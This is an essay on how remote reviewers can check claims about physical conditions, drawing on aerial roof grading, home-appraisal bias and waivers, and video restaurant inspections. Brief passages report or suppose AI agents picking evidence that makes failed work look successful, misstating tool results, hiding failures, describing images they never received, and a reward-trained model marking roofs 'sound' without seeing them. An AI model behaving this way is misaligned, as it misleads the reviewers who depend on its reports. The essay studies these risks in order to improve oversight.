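# Verifying AI claims about the physical world when reviewers are remote

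## What a remote reviewer sees and what is taken on trust

AI systems now report on physical things, such as whether a roof is sound, a contractor finished an installation, a forest is still standing, or a laboratory sample came out as planned. Most people who act on these reports will never see the roof or the forest. They work from photographs, video, sensor readings, records and satellite images. Remote verification means deciding when this material is good enough to act on and when somebody has to go and look.

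A *claim* is a statement by an AI system that a physical condition holds at a particular site. The *reviewer* is the person or body that must decide, without being at the site, whether to accept the claim. *Remote evidence* is anything the reviewer can examine from a distance.

Reviewers work remotely mainly because site visits are slow. *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one field team documents about 20 to 100 buildings a day after a tornado or hurricane. At that rate, one team would have needed about 80 to 400 days to document the 7,964 buildings damaged by the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, whereas aerial photographs of the worst-hit area existed within four days. Independent checking has lagged behind remote review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of AI agents, found better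 evidence that these systems had gained new ways to act than that anyone could independently verify the results.

Home insurance makes a convenient example. Many insurers, according to Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026), feed aerial images into computer-vision models that produce roof condition scores, and those scores may affect the terms of cover and where inspectors go. So suppose an insurer's AI system grades 10,000 roofs from aerial photographs. It flags 800 as damaged and passes the other 9,200 as sound, and the insurer's reviewers work in another city. (This insurer and its numbers are invented. The practice is not.)

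### One roof, from the shingles to the file

Take a single house among the 9,200. A storm has lifted the shingles on its rear slope, underneath an overhanging oak. Five things lie between the shingles and the reviewer's decision:

1. **The condition.** The shingles are up and water is getting in.
2. **Capture.** An aircraft photographs the street from above, on a particular day and at a particular resolution.
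3. **Selection.** A person or a program picks a frame, crops it to the property and sends it on.
4. **Inference.** The AI system works out from the crop what state the roof is in.
5. **Report.** The system enters "sound" in the file.

The reviewer sees the entry in the file and can open the crop with some effort, but takes everything before the crop on trust.

The oak alone may be enough to hide the fault. Sun and colleagues built a model that labels every roof pixel in post-storm photographs, including roof hidden by shadow or trees. Their damage ratio divides the damaged area by the damaged plus the intact area, so hidden roof counts in neither. That is an honest way to handle it, but the ratio describes only the part of the roof that the camera could see. Other faults are hard to see from above. *Recov-Vision* (2025), on recovery after disasters, points out that whether people can live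 in a house may depend on boarded windows and blocked doors, which overhead images tend to miss. What is visible also depends on the camera. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared damage grades from satellite images with grades from much sharper drone images for 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. At least 29% of the grades disagreed, and the satellite set showed markedly less damage.

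Images can also be out of date. Homeowners have complained to the Maine Bureau of Insurance that insurers dropped them over images more than 18 months old, according to its March 2025 bulletin, *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers*. Some states now limit the age of images. Indiana and Louisiana set the limit at two years for insurers that rely on images alone, according to NerdWallet, and Georgia will set it at 12 months starting 1 January 2027. Even an image within the legal limit may predate a repair, as an executive at the imagery firm Nearmap acknowledges in Rabb (2026), *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1*.

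How much this matters depends heavily on the source of the photographs. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa (2026), in *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes*, checked 154 county records of roof material in Gainesville, Florida, against the dates of street photographs. Eighty records failed when checked against crowd-sourced photographs, mostly because the permit archive held a re-roofing permit later than the photograph. Fifteen failed when checked against more recent Google photographs of the same houses. A permit does not prove that anyone replaced the roof, so these are possible mismatches. If the record describes a newer roof than the one in the photograph, a model could read the photograph correctly and still be marked wrong.

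An insurer may review the wrong image even though the aircraft photographs every roof on the street. Some of the Maine complaints were about images of the wrong structure or property, and Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner remarked, in the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery*, that some images barely identify the house. Selection can cause far more trouble when a worker on the roof, or an AI agent, chooses which pictures to send. A sharp photograph of one well-fixed bolt is no evidence about the other thirty. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent can select evidence that makes a failed action look successful.

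The model must then interpret the images it receives. *Use of Aerial Imagery* (North Carolina Department of Insurance, 2025) describes an insurer that relied on unclear drone images and mistook well-kept flower beds for yard waste. Better images do not remove the problem. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 current models on simulated photographs of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair, which were computer-generated so that the correct answers were known exactly. The models were strong at reading labels and number plates but weak at measurements, small parts and spatial relations. In 75% of cases, they described upright tape measures as tilted. That false alarm would annoy an installer, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such models pass bad work.

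The last step can fail on its own. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, and the invented descriptions read just like real ones. So if the crop of our roof fails to upload, the file may still contain a fluent paragraph about its shingles. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) presents a training method that cut the rate of such answers from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%, though it also led to some refusals on good images. The method eliminated the problem for blank images. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, which for an insurer means a photograph of somebody else's roof. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi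 (2026) cite further research on agents whose reports misstate what their tools returned or conceal a failure.

### What the photograph cannot settle

A conscientious reviewer opens the crop and compares it with the file. This is worth doing because it catches the mistake about the flower beds and the description of a picture that never arrived. But it doesn't help with the oak, and it won't reveal that the roofers came in March if the photograph dates from January. The comparison starts at the photograph, so it tests the inference and the report but not the earlier steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally in its framework for human oversight, which says that how well overseers catch errors depends partly on whether the errors are detectable at all.

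The same limit applies, less obviously, to most published accuracy figures. Scoring a claim requires *ground truth*, a measurement that the scorer treats as correct but that can itself be wrong. Sun and colleagues report that their model's damage ratio for Joplin differed from the ground truth by 6.66% on average. But two annotators, with a third checking, had produced that ground truth from the same aerial photographs, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not fully reflect the physical damage. So the 6.66% measures how closely the model's reading of the photographs matches people's reading of them, not how closely either matches the physical damage in Joplin.

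This is standard practice in the field. Manzini and colleagues found 11 datasets for training systems to assess building damage from the air, and in all 11 the labels came from the images. Their own comparison shows how misleading agreement can be. When they compared two satellite images of the same building, the grades differed in only 7.4% of pairs. Anyone who stopped there would have thought the grades solid. The disagreement was roughly four times as large once drone images came in, because two satellites share the same blind spots. (Manzini and colleagues had no inspections from the ground, so they can't say that the drone grades were right either.)

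For a damaged building, they say, ground truth is the label that an inspector assigns after physically examining it. They report that after Hurricane Laura, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, assumed that drone images could replace inspections on the ground. People mislabelled the images, and their mistakes led to the demolition of repairable houses. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspection for future disasters. No AI system was involved, but the case suggests that a better reader of the images would have helped only to the extent that the images showed the actual damage.

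A *site visit* is a check by a person or instrument that goes to the site and is outside the control of the party under scrutiny. A homeowner who walks around with a phone on a video call is supplying remote evidence, because the homeowner decides where the phone points. An inspector on a ladder under the oak compares the shingles directly with the word "sound" in the file. This tests the whole chain, because it can reveal an error whichever intermediate step caused it, but it doesn't identify that step. To learn whether the tree, the date or the model was at fault, someone still has to open the photograph.

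Visits can also produce errors, because inspectors overlook things and arrive later than the aircraft did. Sun and colleagues note that field surveys after a storm are rarely complete before cleanup and temporary repairs change the scene. An inspector who finds a sound roof in June may be looking at one that was damaged in April and has since been repaired.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

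The insurer's reviewers might want to know whether the claim about this one roof is true, how often the system's claims are true, or whether anyone is deceiving them. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction among layers of oversight: correcting single outputs, watching how a system behaves in aggregate, and enforcing rules and contracts. These layers match the reviewers' questions only loosely, particularly for deception, but as with the layers, dealing with one question often leaves the others unanswered.

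Suppose inspectors visit all 800 flagged roofs and find real damage on 720. The insurer now knows whether each flag was right, and that 90% of them were. It has learned almost nothing about the other 9,200 roofs. A *missed fault* is a fault at a site that the AI system reported as sound, like the lifted shingles under the oak. The results of the 800 visits are equally compatible with 92 missed faults (1% of the passed roofs) and 460 (5%).

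In practice, physical inspections tend to follow up on concerns raised by remote images. The State of Connecticut's *Understanding How Insurers Evaluate Roof Risk* describes aerial imagery as a screening tool that a physical inspection may follow if concerns arise. The Maine and North Carolina regulators also want clear information, from an inspection or another source, when images raise a concern but do not settle it. This sensibly protects homeowners from losing their cover over a shadow, which was the regulators' concern, but it sends inspectors to the roofs the system flagged and hardly ever to the ones it passed.

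The percentage of passed roofs that are sound also doesn't show whether a particular roof is sound. The family under the oak still has a leak even if 99% of the passed roofs are sound.

Deception needs separate treatment because it arises from incentives. A *strategic error* is a false claim, or false evidence, produced because someone or some system gains from it. A roofer whose payment depends on a photograph of the finished job might send one of last week's job. A model whose training rewarded closed cases might enter "sound" for roofs whose images never loaded. A remote reviewer may be unable to tell one such case from an honest mistake, so a single false claim is weak evidence of deceit. A low error rate doesn't rule out deceit either. Twenty strategic errors among 10,000 roofs would change the overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and they may well involve the twenty worst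 roofs.

### Where people disagree

There are four competing views on what reviewers should do. Some people think remote evidence is enough, because careful reading of good images and records comes so close to what a visitor would find that a visit mostly adds expense. Their best-documented case is home valuation. Others think a person must go, because cameras and video inspections often miss serious faults. A third group would accept remote claims in bulk, provided that reviewers visit a random sample of sites and use the results to correct the rest. A fourth expects to replace visits altogether, either with sensors secured against tampering or by extracting the information the model itself holds about the site.

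Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions. One is whether errors show in the remote evidence. A better reader will eventually find the lifted shingles if they left some trace in the photograph, but not if the oak hid them completely.

It also matters whether the reporting party adapts to the checks. An oak tree doesn't respond to an inspection schedule, but a roofer who works out which jobs get a visit can do those properly and skimp on the others. The visited roofs are then no longer a guide to the unvisited ones.

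The usefulness of random site visits also depends on whether the faults that matter are common or rare. Three hundred visits to randomly chosen roofs will give a fair estimate of how common a fault is if it affects one roof in twenty, but will probably find no cases if it affects one in five thousand.

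## The case that remote evidence is enough, and what home appraisals show

Supporters of doing without site visits can point to American home lending, where computer models have replaced millions of visits and lenders have tracked what happened to the loans. They argue that visits are slow and expensive, and that visitors have biases and often a reason to please somebody. A model based on good records may value a house more accurately than a visitor would, partly because its estimate isn't influenced by a fee.

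Appraisal visits add expense and delay to a home loan. *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds* (Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu, 2022) cites an official estimate that skipping an appraisal saves $300 to $700 and shortens closing by about seven to ten days. Appraisals for veterans' loans were still taking about seven business days on average in June 2026, according to *VA updates appraisal rules, adjusts fees in some regions* (Nunes, 2026).

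### Four ways to value a house

A lender who finances a house will sell it if the borrower stops paying, so the lender wants to know that the house is worth the contract price, which is the price the buyer and seller agreed on. The lender is a remote reviewer of that claim. Many lenders then sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guarantee mortgages and decide which kinds of valuation they will accept.

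Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, describe the standard appraisal as four steps:

1. **Describe the house.** The appraiser records its size, rooms, condition and quality of construction.
2. **Choose comparables.** These are similar houses nearby that sold recently.
3. **Adjust their prices.** If a comparable has an extra bathroom, the appraiser takes the value of a bathroom off its price.
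4. **Reconcile.** The appraiser weighs the adjusted prices against one another and settles on a single figure.

The last step leaves the appraiser a lot of discretion. Suppose the contract price is $200,000 and the three adjusted prices are $190,000, $196,000 and $205,000. Their simple average is $197,000, which is below the contract price. But if the appraiser decides the most expensive house is the best match and gives it 60% of the weight, the result is just over $200,000.

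Only the description requires someone to be in the house. The rest is desk work, so lenders can divide the job in several ways:

| Method | Who goes to the house | Who or what judges the value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full appraisal | The appraiser | The appraiser |
| Desktop appraisal | Not the appraiser | The appraiser, from records and other people's material |
| Data collector's visit | A data collector | Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software |
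| Waiver based on an automated valuation | Nobody | Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software |

A desktop appraiser may rely on a homeowner, a builder or an estate agent for facts about the house. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Appraisals* requires a floor plan and photographs, and a disinterested source has to verify any information from a party with a financial interest.

An automated valuation is a computer program's estimate of what a property is worth. To get an appraisal waiver, the lender submits the contract price, or its own estimate if the owner is refinancing. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac runs that figure through its internal models and, if it falls within its risk thresholds, offers to go ahead without an appraisal, as the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) explains. Fannie Mae now calls this "value acceptance", which is accurate because the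 software checks whether somebody else's figure is believable, a narrower task than an appraiser's.

### The same house, valued twice

The best evidence that visitors are biased comes from foreclosures. When Fannie Mae took over a house, it hired a local appraiser to value it before putting it on the market. Once a buyer had signed a contract, the buyer's lender sent a second appraiser, who knew the contract price. Both appraisers went to the house. Eriksen and colleagues found 8,533 houses that had both appraisals within six months, between 2012 and 2015, and weren't altered between the two.

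This design avoids a weakness of most earlier research, which compared appraisals with a model's estimates. When the two differ, either may be wrong. For example, an appraiser can see a swimming pool that is missing from the researcher's data. *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting* presents evidence that model errors, combined with lenders' rejection of loans with low appraisals, can make unbiased appraisals look biased. Eriksen and colleagues instead compared appraisals by two people who had both visited the home, and they kept each pair whether or not the sale went through.

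On average, the informed appraisers' values were 5.7% higher than the uninformed appraisers', or 4.2% higher after an adjustment for rising local prices. The difference is much starker in how often the valuation reached the contract price:

| Share at or above the contract price | Appraiser did not know the price | Appraiser knew the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of comparables, as chosen | 68% | 81% |
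| Average of comparables, after adjustment | 54% | 82% |
| Final valuation | 45% | 93% |

Both columns start high because foreclosed houses were often the cheapest in their neighbourhood, so the comparables tended to be better houses. Adjustment should correct for that, and it did for the uninformed appraisers, but the informed appraisers' adjustments left the share where it was. In the reconciliation, the informed appraisers nearly always gave more weight to the more expensive houses when a plain average of the adjusted prices would have fallen short of the contract price, but rarely did so when the average already reached it. The uninformed appraisers' weighting did not change in this way at the contract price.

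Low valuations rose towards the contract price more readily than high ones fell. An appraiser can reasonably treat the price as evidence of value, since somebody has agreed to pay it, but that should move high and low valuations about equally. The two appraisers also worked for different clients, one for the seller and one for the buyer's lender, though it is hard to see why that would produce a break exactly at the contract price. The pattern also appeared outside foreclosures. Among 3.75 million appraisals for ordinary purchases, 92.4% came in at or above the contract price.

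Appraisers have reason to avoid low valuations, which can stop a sale, because they may want more work from the people counting on the sale. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, found more bias when appraisers dealt with loan officers and estate agents they worked with often. Reforms in 2009 barred lenders from influencing appraisers, but appraisers still received the contract price. The share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, also found bias in appraisals from 2015 and 2016.

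A visitor who knows the expected answer does not give a remote reviewer an independent check. The informed appraisers came within 10% of the contract price 84% of the time, against 61% for the uninformed ones. Anyone who scored appraisers by agreement with the price would have concluded that the informed group was better at the job, when they had simply seen the price. The insurer with 10,000 roofs could make the same mistake. If its inspectors see the AI system's verdict of "sound" before they examine a roof, a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence of the roofs' condition. An easy fix is to have inspectors record what they find before they see the claim. Eriksen and colleagues similarly recommend withholding the contract price from appraisers.

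Their results give less support to the view that nobody needs to visit the house. Most of the bias came from how appraisers chose, adjusted and weighted comparables, which is desk work. The informed appraisers did describe the houses a little more favourably, but when Eriksen and colleagues controlled for the descriptions, the gap only shrank from 4.2% to 3.1%. This is a good reason to take the valuation away from the appraiser, but a weaker reason not to send someone to look. A data collector could still visit the house, and a machine could do the valuation.

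### Two visitors, two descriptions

Appraisers' inspections are also inconsistent. Appraisers grade a house's condition and quality of construction on six-point scales. Two appraisers grading the same house gave it the same condition grade only 55.9% of the time, and the same quality grade 60.1% of the time.

Even those figures overstate the appraisers' skill, because most of the houses fell into one or two grades and the appraisers would often have matched by luck. Randomly shuffling the informed appraisers' grades among the houses would still have produced matches for about 47% of the condition grades and 55% of the quality grades, according to a rough calculation from the published cross-tabulations.

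The appraisers agreed least about the houses in the poorest condition. The uninformed appraisers put 909 houses in the category for obvious deferred maintenance, meaning repairs the owner had put off. The informed appraisers agreed on 6.9% of them and graded nearly all the rest higher. Some of that may reflect the informed appraisers wanting the sale to go through. But bias explains only a small part of the overall disagreement, because in many other cases the informed appraisers gave the lower grade. Eriksen and colleagues suspect that the category definitions were unclear or that appraisers weren't following them.

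The appraisers were more consistent on objective facts, but they still disagreed. They reported different numbers of bedrooms in 8.7% of the houses. Their figures for living area differed by more than 1% in 59.4% of the houses, yet the two averages were almost identical, at about 1,670 and 1,666 square feet. Errors of this kind largely cancel out across thousands of houses, which matters for correcting a model with a sample of visits but doesn't help an owner whose house was measured wrongly.

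If two people who have both walked through a house disagree this often about its condition, a model using remote evidence can't fairly be expected to match either of them much more closely than they match each other. One visitor's grade is also poor ground truth. Whether the same is true of other kinds of inspection depends on the question. Inspectors can agree much more easily on whether water is coming through the ceiling than on how to rate the construction from one to six.

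Some of the inconsistency looks deliberate. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu (2024), in *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, collected more than 28 million property descriptions from 4.6 million loan applications and looked for properties that the same appraiser had described more than once. Some appraisers understated a comparable's features when the house they were valuing had a contract price above an automated estimate. Making the comparable appear smaller than it was raises the appraised value through the adjustment step, because the house being valued looks better beside it. Highly leveraged borrowers whose appraisals contained inconsistent descriptions were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

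Carelessness must also account for much of the inconsistency. An earlier version of the research, *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias* by Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, found that 98% of properties had at least one of seven features reported inconsistently, and fraud is unlikely to explain all of that. The way the researchers found the pattern helps the case for remote evidence. They compared an appraiser's reports with one another without visiting the properties, and nobody inspecting a single house could have made that comparison.

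### Can a model do better?

A valuation can be less biased without being more accurate. *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, by Bogin and Shui (2018) of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, illustrates the difference. About 25% of rural appraisals exceeded the contract price by more than 5%, compared with 12.7% of urban ones. Rural appraisers have fewer comparable sales to go on and the houses vary more, which leaves more room for judgment and presumably for wishful thinking.

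Bogin and Shui then trained several models on 336,216 rural purchases and tested them on another 84,154. The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 72% of the variation in the logarithm of price, while an ordinary regression explained 68%.

The random forest's typical error was around 30% of the price. The uninformed appraisers in the foreclosure study, who had walked through the house, came within 10% of the eventual price 61% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the houses were different and Bogin and Shui were comparing statistical methods, not trying to produce up-to-date valuations. Commercial models probably do better. Still, using a model like this instead of a visiting appraiser would replace a bias in one direction with frequent large errors in both directions.

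Appraisers have attacked the paper for a related reason. On AppraisersBlogs, the American Guild of Appraisers said the model's error was 7.8% at best, and that no appraiser could miss by that much without risking their licence. But appraisers seem to meet that standard only when they already know the contract price. When they didn't, 39% of the foreclosure valuations were more than 10% away from the eventual contract price.

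The models also owe a good deal to visitors. Bogin and Shui's data came from appraisal reports, so the inputs included condition and quality as appraisers had graded them. When they cut the inputs down to basics such as bedrooms, bathrooms, age and location by state, to imitate public records, the random forest explained only 49% of the variation. (The short list left out living area, which many public records do contain, so the drop probably overstates what the visits contributed.)

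### The loans that skipped the appraisal

A lender may not much mind an imprecise valuation if the loan gets repaid, so Karamon and McManus (2024), in *Lowering Credit Risk*, looked at repayment. They studied 5.54 million loans made between 2017 and 2023 that were eligible for Freddie Mac's waiver programme. About 3.26 million used a waiver and the other 2.28 million had an appraisal.

Borrowers with waivers had better credit scores and slightly smaller debts relative to their incomes, so Karamon and McManus used a statistical model to control for those differences, along with the size and purpose of the loan, the type of property, the state and other factors. After these adjustments, loans with waivers were 8.9% less likely to fall at least 90 days behind, which amounts to about 11 fewer delinquent loans in every 10,000. During the pandemic, many borrowers paused their payments under a relief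 scheme known as forbearance. Without those cases, the difference was 13.9%, or about 9 fewer delinquent loans in every 10,000.

At $500 an appraisal, the waivers also saved borrowers about $1.63 billion. The loans did slightly better without the visits, which on its face supports the case for remote evidence.

Freddie Mac chose which loans got the waivers, which could bias the comparison. Its software offers a waiver only when the claimed value looks safe, using unpublished criteria that the statistical model can't fully control for. The comparison group includes loans that the software turned down, and these might have gone bad more often whether or not an appraiser visited.

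Karamon and McManus acknowledge this in a footnote and try to address it with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a loan gets a waiver but has no other connection with whether the borrower pays. Differences in repayment that follow from it should then reflect the waiver and not the selection. Their instrument was whether Freddie Mac had a value forecast for the property when the loan was made. The estimated benefit shrank by 63%, or by 57% with forbearance excluded. If the headline figures shrank in proportion, they would fall to about 3% and 6%. The new estimates were also too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original estimates.

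Early repayment may account for part of the rest. Refinances made up 87% of the loans with waivers and 55% of those without. Borrowers with waivers were also more likely to refinance again, which pays off the old loan so that it can no longer fall behind. Karamon and McManus acknowledge that this gives the waiver loans an advantage.

Freddie Mac was also evaluating its own programme, Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE), in a study subtitled *The Case for ACE*. Because it guarantees these loans and loses money when they fail, it had good reason to want accurate results, but it had equally good reason to publish favourable ones. The foreclosure study has a milder version of the same problem, since three of its four authors worked at Fannie Mae, which also offers appraisal waivers.

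The Freddie Mac study is decent evidence that waivers did no great harm to the loans that received them. It's much weaker evidence that skipping the appraisal improved anything, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had waived appraisals on the loans it turned down for waivers, because those houses were still visited. Freddie Mac seems to have software that is good at picking out houses where a visit adds little. Similar software for roofs would be useful to an insurer, but it would still need inspectors for the roofs where the software's results were inconclusive.

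### Wider waivers and a rule on random checks

In 2025 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac extended waivers to riskier loans, raising the limit for purchases from 80% of the house's value to 90% for waivers with no visit and 97% for those with a data collector's visit. NAR (2024), the American estate agents' association, had asked the FHFA to halt the change. NAR accepted waivers in some low-risk situations, but objected that the companies had published little about how the data-collection programme was performing and nothing about how they would prevent systematic abuse. It regards an independent valuation by a licensed appraiser as best practice.

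The objection from estate agents and appraisers has substance, even though both earn a living from house sales and appraisers lose a fee with every waiver. An 80% loan is still covered if the house's true value is 20% below its valuation. At 90% the margin is 10%, and at 97% it's 3%. The companies' own rules require someone to visit the house when the margin gets very thin. The Freddie Mac study can't settle whether the wider waivers are safe, because its loans date from before the change, when purchases with loans above 80% didn't qualify.

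Waivers were most common during the pandemic refinancing boom, when they covered nearly 40% of the mortgages that Freddie Mac funded in the third quarter of 2020. They are less common for purchases. In September 2025, 16.5% of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.9% of Fannie Mae's closed with a waiver, according to the Appraisal Institute's *The GSE Risk Barometer* (2025). Another 2.4% or so at each company used data-collection alternatives. The wider limits helped raise Fannie Mae's share of waivers in the band between 80% and 90% from about 2% in February to about 17% in September.

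Pressure to use them grew in 2026. A new, more detailed appraisal report format became mandatory on 2 November, though lenders could apply for an exception (Finkelstein, 2026, *Not ready for UAD 3.6 by Nov. 2?*). Some lenders planned to rely on waivers in case the change drove away older appraisers and raised fees (McNamara, 2026, *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*). By October, the president of a mortgage brokers' association spoke of $300 price gaps and delays of three to five days (Sexton, 2026, *Appraisal changes raise key questions for brokers, NAMB president says*).

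Since 1 October 2025, a US federal rule has required institutions that use automated valuations for mortgage decisions to have controls that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulation of data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest and comply with discrimination law. The controls must also require "random sample testing and reviews". The rule covers Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's decisions to waive appraisals. It makes the two companies responsible for testing their own models, partly because lenders had complained that they couldn't see how the models worked. It does not cover appraisers who consult a model while preparing an appraisal, because they must be able to support the valuation independently.

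Random testing is a sensible requirement because it also covers cases that nobody had reason to doubt. But the agencies let each institution design its own tests, explaining in the Federal Register that more prescriptive standards would be harder to adapt as new issues arise. An institution could therefore compare a random sample of valuations with later sale prices, without sending anyone to a house. That would catch a model that overvalues a whole district, but it might never reveal a rotten floor that the model didn't account for if the buyer hadn't noticed it either.

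### Why mortgages suit this view

One advantage home lending has over many other kinds of remote checking is decades of earlier visits. When Fannie Mae's software decides whether to offer a waiver, it relies partly on earlier appraisals and their quality, as Bosshardt and colleagues explain. So in many cases someone has already visited the house, which works as long as the house hasn't changed much since. But the records go out of date as waivers are used, because a sale without a visit adds a price but no new description of the house.

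A claim about a home's value is also unusually easy to test remotely, because houses sell all the time and each sale provides a price for a house the model has never seen. There is no comparable check on the condition of a roof or the wiring behind a wall. A model can value a house fairly well without knowing about either, because most houses of that size on that street are in reasonable repair. Knowing what is typical of the street is not much help in verifying that a particular roof is sound.

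Loan defaults provide a check on valuations that doesn't depend on an appraiser's opinion or a model's estimate. When lenders overvalue houses, more of their loans go bad, and the losses show up in the accounts even if nobody visited the houses. But this check is slow. In the Freddie Mac data for loans made before mid-2020, the gap in defaults between loans with and without appraisal waivers was negligible at first and took 50 months to exceed 0.12 percentage points. The check is also noisy, since people mostly stop paying because of problems with their income. And rising prices can hide a bad valuation for years, because a borrower in trouble can sell the house and pay off the loan. Just before the 2008 crash, more than 98% of appraisals were at or above the sale price, and the defaults came afterwards.

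Lenders can wait for this signal because the loss from a wrong valuation is financial, and the borrower's deposit absorbs the first part of it. They can tighten the model once the defaults come in. Insurers get a similar signal from their claims a few winters later, but bad wiring may give no signal until the house catches fire.

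## The case that someone must go, and what remote inspections miss

An electrician who visits a house can take the cover off a socket, test the circuit and notice a smell of burning. People who think someone must visit in person argue that many serious faults, like bad wiring, can be found only when a person does something at the site.

The case for sending someone would hold even with better cameras, because in most video inspections the person under inspection holds the phone. An inspector in the room can turn round and look behind the door, but a remote inspector has to ask, and may get only a quick sweep of the room or a dropped connection. Video inspections also usually need an appointment, which gives people time to clean up, make a temporary repair or move something out of sight.

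Some conditions don't show in any picture. A refrigerator that is too warm looks just like a cold one. A roof with rotten boards under good shingles may look fine until somebody steps on it. Instruments can show some of these conditions remotely. For example, a cook can hold a thermometer up to the camera, but the reviewer then has to trust the cook's choice of which dish to test.

All of this applies to AI systems that grade photographs. Grading a roofer's own pictures of a finished job is in effect an announced inspection in which the roofer chooses what to show.

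### Video inspections of kitchens in Arizona

The most informative test took place in Maricopa County, Arizona, where health inspectors normally visit restaurants and other kitchens unannounced two to four times a year. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, they began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and other places with vulnerable people by scheduled video call. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) uses inspection records from 2018 to 2022 to compare 619 establishments that moved to video with 13,660 that did not.

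Because hospital kitchens differ from restaurants, Makofske measured how much each kitchen's violations had changed from its own earlier record, rather than comparing the two types directly. He then compared this change with the change at kitchens that had surprise visits in the same fortnight. This works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They had followed the same trend before May 2020, and 116 surprise visits to the video group in the first weeks of the pandemic found no unusual change.

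If inspectors record fewer violations on video, either staff fixed problems before the call or the inspector couldn't see them. To isolate the effect of advance notice, Makofske picked out five of the 52 violation codes in the data. They cover clean and sanitised food surfaces, cold storage and hot holding temperatures, cooling equipment, and the time food takes to cool. Inspectors check these with a thermometer or a test strip, whether in person or on video. On a video call, the person in charge had to calibrate the thermometer, open containers in the walk-in refrigerator and show the readings. Food that was too warm should have failed either way, so a drop in these five violations should reflect what staff did before the call.

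The table gives the results from the 2025 revision of the study, which Makofske published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*. (A 2024 draft put the last two figures at 39% and 25%.)

| What inspectors recorded | Change from the video group's earlier average |
| --- | --- |
| The five tested violations, on video | 53% fewer |
| The five tested violations, at later surprise visits | Almost no change |
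| All violations, on video | 41% fewer |
| All violations, at the first surprise visit after video | 28% more |

About 94% of the drop in the five tested violations was already present at a kitchen's first video inspection, before staff could have learned anything from one, and the drop disappeared as soon as surprise visits resumed. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that hygiene really improved, as county officials had hoped it would if handling the thermometer taught staff better habits.

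The county didn't publicly announce that inspectors were coming back in person. The extra violations at the first surprise visit suggest that kitchens had let their standards slip while they expected only video calls. By the second consecutive surprise visit, the number of violations, weighted by severity, was close to its old level.

The decline in standards is less certain than the drop in violations found by video. In the draft, the 25% increase had a margin of error from roughly 13% to 38%. When Makofske gave minor violations a quarter of the weight of serious ones, the increase was only 14.5%, so the extra violations were disproportionately minor.

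Scaled so that a kitchen's usual count is 100, the revised figures are 59 for a video inspection and 128 for the first surprise visit afterwards. By a rough calculation that assumes standards were the same on both occasions, the video inspections picked up a little under half of what a surprise visit would have found. Some of the difference is food that really was at the right temperature during the call but may not have been an hour later.

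The decline was concentrated in kitchens with bad records. Video inspections seem to have done the least harm in kitchens with no violations in 2018, where results hardly changed. Among the higher-risk kitchens with the worst results that year, the severity-weighted violation count at the first surprise visit was 31% to 46% above its earlier average, depending on Makofske's cutoff for the worst results.

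### How much of the loss came from notice

Makofske calls remote inspections "a remarkably poor substitute for unannounced on-site visits" wherever conditions can change between the booking and the call. The evidence supports this for Maricopa's kitchens, but the county changed two things at once:

| | Without notice | With notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On site | The county's ordinary inspections | No group in the study |
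| By video | No group in the study | The county's pandemic inspections |

The five tested violations avoid this problem only if they were no harder to detect by video. That's a reasonable assumption, but the person in charge was holding the thermometer, and someone who knows which tray of chicken has been sitting out can test a different one. Some of the 53% may therefore come from that person's control of the camera and thermometer. For the other 47 codes, the study can't separate the effects of notice, a poor view and declining standards.

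There are signs that advance notice caused much of the drop in recorded violations. In the draft, a video inspection recorded 0.254 fewer violations than usual, and the five tested codes accounted for 0.143 of that. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only an approximate result, because the two samples differ slightly, but it suggests that violations of the other codes fell by about 28%. That is roughly half as steep as the fall for the five, even though many of the other violations should have been harder to see on video. The difference may be because staff can chill food before a call much more easily than they can repair a wall. Slipping standards may also have left more of the other violations for inspectors to find.

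Makofske also offers a weaker sign. Kitchens in Maricopa choose before each inspection whether the county will publish their grade. The share choosing publication rose by about five percentage points for video inspections, from an average of 80%, which may mean the staff expected to do well. But it was also about four points higher at later surprise visits, when they had no warning.

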